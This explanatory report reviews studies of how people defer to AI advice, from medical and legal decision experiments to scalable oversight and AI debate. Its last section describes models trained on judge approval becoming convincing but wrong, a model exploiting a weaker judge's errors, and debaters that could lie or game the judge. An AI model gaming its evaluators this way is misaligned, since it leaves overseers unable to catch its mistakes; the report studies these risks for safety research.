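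| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. Practising without the AI first did not protect people, since their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the advice appeared. Noticing that the AI was fallible did not necessarily help either. In the third experiment, about 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its advice.

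The AI also influenced how people classified samples on which it had never given advice. Vicente and Matute included some samples with equal amounts of each colour, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet seen it.

Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have been slow to start paying full attention again, or may have learned a wrong rule. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. Inattention alone should have caused just as many mistakes on samples with the opposite 60/40 mix, which should have been equally hard, but participants who no longer had the AI's help got only 1–2% of those wrong.

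The participants were not doctors, the task was artificial, and the second phase came straight after the first. Nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, whereas a doctor might find out from a later test result. The experiments show that people can inherit an AI's error, but not how long the error lasts in someone with years of training.

### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence from real practice concerns colonoscopy, an exam of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of exams in which they find at least one adenoma.

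*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Afterwards, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

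They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. They were too rare for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that doctors began overlooking them.

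The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

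Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to Scimex, a science news service. That is more than the 22.4% without AI in the same period, but less than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients could explain why both later rates were lower. So could a real loss of skill, if the AI made up for only part of it. In that case, trials that compare doctors with and without AI would exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors working without it would already have lost skill from using it.

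In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign interpretation. Doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if doctors can no longer manage when the AI fails. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

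### What did later studies find?

Later research has been more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years. Their detection rate in examinations without AI did not fall after the centre started using AI, and the doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas got better. However, some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a harmful effect.

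The most direct follow-up is by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they had given it up. The study counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

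| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors clearly did better with the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI changed significantly from the first phase to the last. But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate fall for experienced doctors, from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had all gained experience by the last phase, and some of them did very few examinations in it.

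The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. Its experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

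The effect on trainees might even be positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later examinations by doctors who had trained with AI. But the study compared only six doctors, and differences in individual talent could easily explain this.

The one warning sign comes from a short study, has several possible explanations, and has not been clearly confirmed. In a 2026 review of the wider literature on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

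### Inherited error and lost skill

The tissue-sample experiments are about inherited errors and the Polish colonoscopy study is about lost skill, though people sometimes cite both as evidence for the same danger. People who inherit an error make the AI's particular mistake, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, whereas people who lose skill do worse in general, and their mistakes needn't resemble the AI's. The Polish study counted how often doctors found adenomas, not which ones they missed, so it can't show whether they had started to overlook the same growths as the AI.

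A test could distinguish inherited errors from a general loss of skill. People would judge equally hard cases without AI, some that the AI gets wrong and some that it gets right. Inherited errors would raise their error rate only on the cases the AI gets wrong, while a general loss of skill would raise it on both.

The difference matters for the feedback loop. Lost skill makes reviewers catch fewer mistakes. If the active reviewers in the earlier example caught 23% of wrong answers instead of 46%, and still spoiled 4% of right ones, accuracy would settle at about 85% instead of 92%. Practice could restore their skill, and they would still correct some of the model's errors as long as their own mistakes differ from the model's.

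Errors that reviewers have learned from a model are harder for them to correct, because they and the model are wrong about the same cases. They would leave the model's mistakes in place and repeat them when labelling new cases, even with the model's answer hidden. Their labels would look like the fresh human data that is supposed to limit bias. To correct these errors, a hospital would need labels from people who had never worked with the model, or outside evidence such as tissue samples.

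## What reduces errors when people decide with AI?

Rejecting a wrong AI answer stops the mistake from spreading and keeps it out of the records that later models learn from. But making people more suspicious of every answer can do more harm than good, according to the reviewer formula. A remedy has to help people reject wrong advice without rejecting good advice.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

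People defer more to an AI when they see its answer first, so the obvious remedy is to hide that answer until they have recorded their own. Psychologists call this kind of step *cognitive forcing* because it interrupts quick acceptance and pushes people to think the case through.

In an early test, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), when the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its answer did better and followed it less often than people who saw its answer first, though they still followed it sometimes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that users found frustrating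 or cumbersome.

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments that simulated a court. In the first, 150 people from Spain read testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also rated each defendant, and its rating contradicted the testimony in the third case. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating and confirming or changing it.

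In the case that the AI got wrong, people who judged before seeing its rating did not do significantly better once they saw it. With the rating in view, 43% of them chose the right verdict, against 34% of the other group. Before seeing the rating, 66% of those who judged first had given the right verdict, against 37% of those who had already seen it. That larger gap mainly shows how much harm the advice did, because the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice on the case.

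Only 25 of the 150 participants fully agreed with the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported. Counting only full agreement with the AI would have missed most of the errors.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer testimony, and the AI was wrong about three of the defendants. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 before seeing the AI's wrong rating and at 28 after. Once people had seen the rating, it again made no difference whether they had judged the case first. Of those who had, 31% were right about all three defendants the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

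### A failing system

A trial from November 2026 tested the same remedy on an AI system that was breaking down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

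The researchers had edited the AI's suggestions so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's suggestion first, and the other half had to give their own classification before it appeared.

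Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. People's unaided first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. In the last three blocks, those first answers were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help, so the AI was leading people to change right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

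Schlicker and colleagues predicted that judging first would protect people. In the last block, however, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's suggestion first. The reversal may not mean much, because each group had only 24 people and the final block was so unusual, but there is no sign of the expected benefit. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

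People who record their own answer first can see when they disagree with the AI, but not who is right. Someone who believes that the AI is 96% accurate will usually conclude that the AI is right. The participants' confidence in their own first answers fell during the trial, although those answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They may have taken the disagreements as evidence of their own mistakes.

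*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three different forcing steps also failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Schlicker and colleagues reasonably argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to notice a malfunction, although no real system is likely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. If a hospital rechecks 100 random cases against reliable diagnoses, it should find about four errors when the system is 96% accurate and about 40 when accuracy has dropped to 60%. A doctor who rarely learns the true diagnosis can't count errors this way.

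### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

If the person judges first, their answer can influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice.

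Physicians who answered before the AI had to paste their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. The physician then gets a second opinion that partly repeats their own. Software could avoid this by making the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

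The case for judging first as a defence against wrong advice is therefore weaker than the early work suggested. Judging first still provides the initial answers needed to measure the AI's influence.

### Warnings

A warning takes less effort than forcing because the system only has to display a sentence. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with the tissue-sample task from their earlier study.

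In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In the other two, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives people's error rates on the one mix of colours that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task:

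| Experiment | What people read | With the AI | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

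People who had read about the AI's errors always did better than those who had not, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The two wordings of the same fact did not differ significantly. The second experiment found a clear overall benefit. The third repeated the second with an extra control group and found almost no benefit while people were using the AI.

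The later figures from the third experiment, 15% with a warning and 24% without, are not significantly different either. Vicente and Matute still infer that the warning protected people, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be, because the warned group may also have done worse than people who never had the AI, but by too little to reach significance.

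The warnings apparently did not make people reject good advice, since error rates in the first experiment were about the same in every group for samples that the AI classified correctly. But people could classify nearly all of these samples without help, so rejecting the AI's advice would have caused few errors. A doctor who read the same warning before assessing difficult scans might well reject correct recommendations that she needed.

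General warnings also leave out the most useful information, which is when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, whether or not they had read a warning. On average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%, but they still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong. A 20-hour course also didn't stop the physicians in Pakistan from following planted errors.

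### Explanations

Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments up to 2023, although they could do better than warnings because they are about the case at hand. One reason may be that many explanations are no easier to check than the answer itself. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI.

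If an AI says that a tenant may end a lease early and quotes the clause, a reader can look up the clause in seconds. But if it says that a scan is healthy because the tissue looks uniform, a radiologist has to go over the whole scan again to check. A busy person may instead trust the answer simply because it came with a reason.

In one study from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. An explanation then left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made the students more confident.

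In two further studies, different groups of 20 students received different kinds of support, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten. One study used the visual puzzles and the other used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test:

| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
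|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic | Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Visual | Explanation by the AI | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations improved both rates. Students who had them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, however, the same rates would make students right only about 87% of the time. In the visual task, the differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant. A written argument is presumably easier to check against a written question than against a picture, but the two studies also used different models.

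The largest recent test with doctors is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In this 2026 study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations:

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Gain over no AI |
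|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to spot the model's errors, but their results support this only in comparison with the list of five, which may have given radiologists the impression that it covered every possibility. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Their advantage over that group seems to come from accepting more of the right diagnoses and receiving more of them.

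The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's output was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this restriction also removed the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The experiment therefore supports showing the reasoning, but more because it makes good advice convincing than because it exposes errors.

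Asking people which explanations they like is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 clinicians explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format changed how long they took and how much they trusted the AI, but not how accurate they were. Average accuracy was above 95% with both the more and the less reliable AI, so a better format could have raised it only slightly.

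### Confidence displays

A system can also show a confidence score for each answer, so that people know which answers to check more closely. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and a doctor has time to examine 20 closely. If eight of the mistakes are among the 20 answers with the lowest scores, she has a chance to catch most of them. If the scores are the same for wrong answers as for right ones, she can expect only two of the mistakes to be among her 20.

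Cohen and colleagues observed this difference. In the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students some reason for doubt. On the logic questions, it often gave a wrong answer a very high probability, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

People respond to the certainty an AI displays, whether or not it is justified. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The kind of explanation they saw had no effect on their confidence.

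Confidence displays are likely to fail on errors the model learned from people. A model trained on labels from doctors who always mark a certain faint lesion as "healthy" will be very confident that such scans are healthy. The display would then steer a reviewer away from the scans she most needs to see.

One way around this is to ask other models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each judged six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. Each rating was an average across three language models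 from different families.

Physicians who saw the traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result for a warning so far, probably because the cues pointed to particular cases. But the score combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the physicians also rejected more good advice. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the three rating models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. Models trained on similar data may well share naturally occurring errors, in which case the light would be green for flawed advice.

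### Dividing the cases

With all of these remedies, a person still decides whether to accept the AI's answer. An organisation can instead send each case to either the AI or the person, whichever is more likely to get it right. Computer scientists call it *learning to defer* when a model learns which cases to hand over.

Suppose that a hospital receives 900 clear scans and 100 faint ones:

| | AI | Doctor |
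|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 900 clear scans | 18 (2%) | 90 (10%) |
| Errors on the 100 faint scans | 60 (60%) | 20 (20%) |
| Total errors | 78 | 110 |

If the AI reads the clear scans and the doctor reads the faint ones, they make 38 errors in total. That is half as many as the AI makes alone, even though the doctor makes more errors than the AI overall. She can't overturn the AI's right answers on clear scans, and the AI can't sway her on faint ones because she never sees its answer.

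To divide the work like this, the hospital has to know each side's error rate on each kind of case, because the overall totals would suggest giving everything to the AI. It has to measure those rates against independent evidence, such as tissue samples. It also needs a way to recognise faint scans before anyone has diagnosed them. If its software recognises only half, the AI will handle the other 50 and get 30 wrong, which brings the total to 58 errors.

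There is little direct evidence on whether giving people and AI separate parts of a task reduces errors, and the few experiments up to 2023 were inconclusive. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have performed on their visual puzzles. The rule uses the AI's answer when its first choice has a much higher probability than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the AI's probabilities.

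The rule did better than the students only because it kept more of the AI's right answers, 95% compared with 76%. It corrected fewer of the AI's wrong answers, 31% compared with 37.5%. The rule's result was calculated afterwards, using answers from students who had already seen the AI's choice. It might be different if students saw only the puzzles assigned to them.

Dividing the cases also means that each scan is read only once, so nobody would catch the AI's 18 errors on clear scans. Agudo and colleagues suggest a more thorough arrangement, in which the person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee examines any disagreement. If the errors in the hospital example are independent within each kind of scan, the doctor and the AI will disagree on about 160 scans. Even if the committee settles them all correctly, about 14 errors will remain where the doctor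 and the AI made the same mistake. That is fewer than 38, but the doctor has to read all 1,000 scans instead of 100, and the committee needs a way to find out who was right.

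## Can people supervise AI systems that know more than they do?

Most of the remedies so far depend on somebody eventually learning the right answer, through a tissue sample, a better scan or a committee with time to investigate. Developers also want AI systems to do work that has no such check, such as research that goes beyond what its reviewers know. People then have to judge the work largely by how convincing it looks.

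### Approval without correctness

Suppose that an AI system answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly. Judges approve all the right answers, catch 70 of the mistakes and approve the other 30. A developer then trains the system on their verdicts until they no longer reject anything. This could happen in two ways:

| | Before training | Rejected answers became right | Rejected answers became convincing but stayed wrong |
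|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 970 | 900 |
| Mistakes that judges catch | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes that judges miss | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Answers that judges approve | 930 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The judges approve everything whether the system has become more accurate or only more persuasive, so they can't tell which has happened. Even if it has become more accurate, they no longer work as a check, because they miss every remaining mistake. They caught 70% of mistakes before the system was trained and catch none afterwards, although their skill hasn't changed.

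In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems with known answers, using the verdicts of a weaker model that acted as judge. The scores the judge gave kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell as the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Because the judge was an AI, the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to fool people.

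### Scalable oversight and debate

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people reliably judge AI work that is beyond their unaided ability. AISI describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is dependable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes long legal contracts. A person may be able to judge any one passage, but reading a whole contract to produce one training label would cost far too much.

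Some methods give the judge an AI assistant. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, described a Google DeepMind project in which an assistant researched the factual claims in a chatbot's answers and wrote a report for raters. She warned that when the assistant is wrong, raters can do worse than they would alone, even if its help raises their average accuracy. Automation bias can therefore also affect the people who are supposed to correct the AI.

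In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Suppose one system says that a 200-page contract lets a tenant leave early. The other replies that clause 88 takes away the right that clause 12 grants. The judge then only has to compare two clauses, without reading all 200 pages or knowing where to look.

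*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. One of the researchers behind the sketch, posting on a forum as Marie_DB, gives two reasons to expect better judgements from debate. The first is that people can often evaluate a flaw they would never have found themselves. The second is that in some versions of debate, people judge only a single small claim, which the debaters have picked as the most likely to decide the matter.

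Chen and colleagues point out that the method assumes the two systems have equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. This last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That may not always be true, because a dishonest debater might construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

The human judge's reliability is also uncertain. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell raised this concern in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which argues that aligning advanced AI depends on open questions about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments on people can answer them. The 2025 sketch narrows the concern to systematic error, but leaves open how much of it would be acceptable. Among other things, it suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people are likely to get wrong.

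Debate helped in the Google DeepMind experiment. When a second model, the critic, criticised the first model's answers, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the trained model reached a higher peak accuracy. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also warns that without limits on the two debating models, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

### Do assisted judges catch the model's errors?

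An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone, which suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough to supervise a model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On 399 factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. If people had been exposing the model's mistakes by questioning it, longer conversations should have helped.

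Recchia and colleagues suspect that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. The transcripts can't prove this, because easy questions probably also led to short conversations. Still, the strategy could produce impressive results without any real supervision. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and has to guess the other 60, and a model is right on 70% of both groups. Each would score about 70 alone. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the pair scores 82, even though the person has caught none of the model's 18 mistakes on those 60. On a harder set, where the person knows only five answers and the model is still right on 70%, the pair would score about 72.

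Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not distinguishable from the model's 75%.

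The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. It recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they:

1. estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right
2. read an answer from gpt-4-0613, a 2023 model, and revised their estimate
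3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the same model had written to help people check its answer. The list made no significant difference overall, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer without research would have scored slightly higher than either group.

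Doing research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the 12 wrong ones, although their confidence rose less for those. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is good evidence that the model is right only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose a person is 75% sure that the model is right, and that their searches never turn up a false contradiction. If searching exposes 80% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction should make them about 94% sure, but if it exposes only 10%, they should be about 77% sure. The participants were working in unfamiliar fields, and for the answers that the model got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely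 to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and expert judges might do better. Both models are also more than three years old, so the error rates can't be applied to current systems. But a more accurate model would give people even more reason to defer to it.

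Recchia and colleagues' most useful recommendation is to compare a method with accepting a model's own best answer, which is the practical alternative to debate. Many debate experiments instead use an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, which is much easier to beat than a model giving its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges advised by a leading model had done better than the model's own best answers.

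### Debate with human judges in 2026

A larger experiment from October 2026 found that debate helped people, though it used the easier comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about science and technology. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded early research into them.

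Participants chose a statement, then saw more arguments and chose again. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three short contributions. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others:

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

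The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but this group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so changing answers at random could also have raised its score. A score of 57.6% on a two-choice question is also far too low for dependable supervision. The AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges averaged about 80% correct before any debate, without being prompted to hold particular beliefs. On these questions, accepting a weaker model's answer would therefore have worked better than having a person judge a debate between stronger models.

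Debate did not reliably help the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models may already have had many of the facts.

Supervision could also become harder as the gap in ability between supervisor and system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but all four games worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

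### Confidence, pooling and discussion

Developers can also change how the judging is done. AISI asks in its research agenda whether they could reduce systematic error by giving more weight to confident ratings, pooling several people's ratings, or letting raters discuss a case before rating it. Carro and colleagues provide early evidence on all three.

After the experiment, the researchers combined individual answers into group votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussing a debate in small groups after reading it did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

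Weighting judgements by confidence works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right. After the debates, they were. About 61% of all individual judgements were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence rating of at least 75 out of 100. But in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, research made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Giving more weight to confident answers in that case could strengthen an error that many raters shared.

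In a study by Carro and colleagues, discussion among AI judges helped only when the judges differed. Each judge was instructed to start with a true or false belief about the topic, and panels of seven then discussed a debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy in panels of copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they gave up right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. But the result fits the general rule that extra judges help less when they make the same errors.

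### Arguments that survive human error

Pooling and discussion are attempts to make human answers more accurate. In 2025 researchers at AISI proposed a different approach, which accepts that some human answers will be wrong without anyone knowing which, and changes the rules of debate to allow for them. In outline:

1. Assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions.
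2. One AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues against it. They break the claim down into small questions for a human judge.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument still holds.

Bob doesn't have to use this power honestly, but he could use it to correct every mistake the judge makes, because by assumption there are no more mistakes than he can rewrite. An argument that survives anything Bob might do would therefore also survive having all its human errors corrected.

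Suppose that there are 100 equally common questions about a contract and ε is 2%, so Bob can rewrite two answers. Alice claims that the tenant may leave early, and all the judge's answers support her:

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must rewrite to defeat it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One clause settles the matter | 1 | Alice loses |
| Three conditions must all hold | 1 | Alice loses |
| Any one of three clauses is enough | 3 | Alice wins |

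In the last row, the claim could be false only if the judge had misread all three clauses, which the assumption rules out. The drawback is that Alice loses in the first two rows even if the judge made no mistake, because the method rejects true claims when the only arguments for them depend on too few human answers.

If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when some argument could withstand a fraction ε of errors. The outcome with real systems is less clear. Bob can't write down a verdict on every possible question in advance, so the proposal uses a saved copy of him to decide whether to mark each question as it comes up. The organisers reset the copy each time and test it on random questions to make sure it doesn't mark too many. But to choose well, the copy would need to have thought through much of the debate beforehand, which could be very hard.

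The biggest difficulty is deciding which questions ε refers to. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, or 1%. Trained debaters might ask almost entirely about those 100. If Bob's limit were 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he could correct hardly any of the errors. If it were 1% of ordinary questions, he could rewrite all 100 answers, and Alice would struggle to defend even a true claim. According to the proposal itself, a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough to make debate safe. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people rarely get those wrong.

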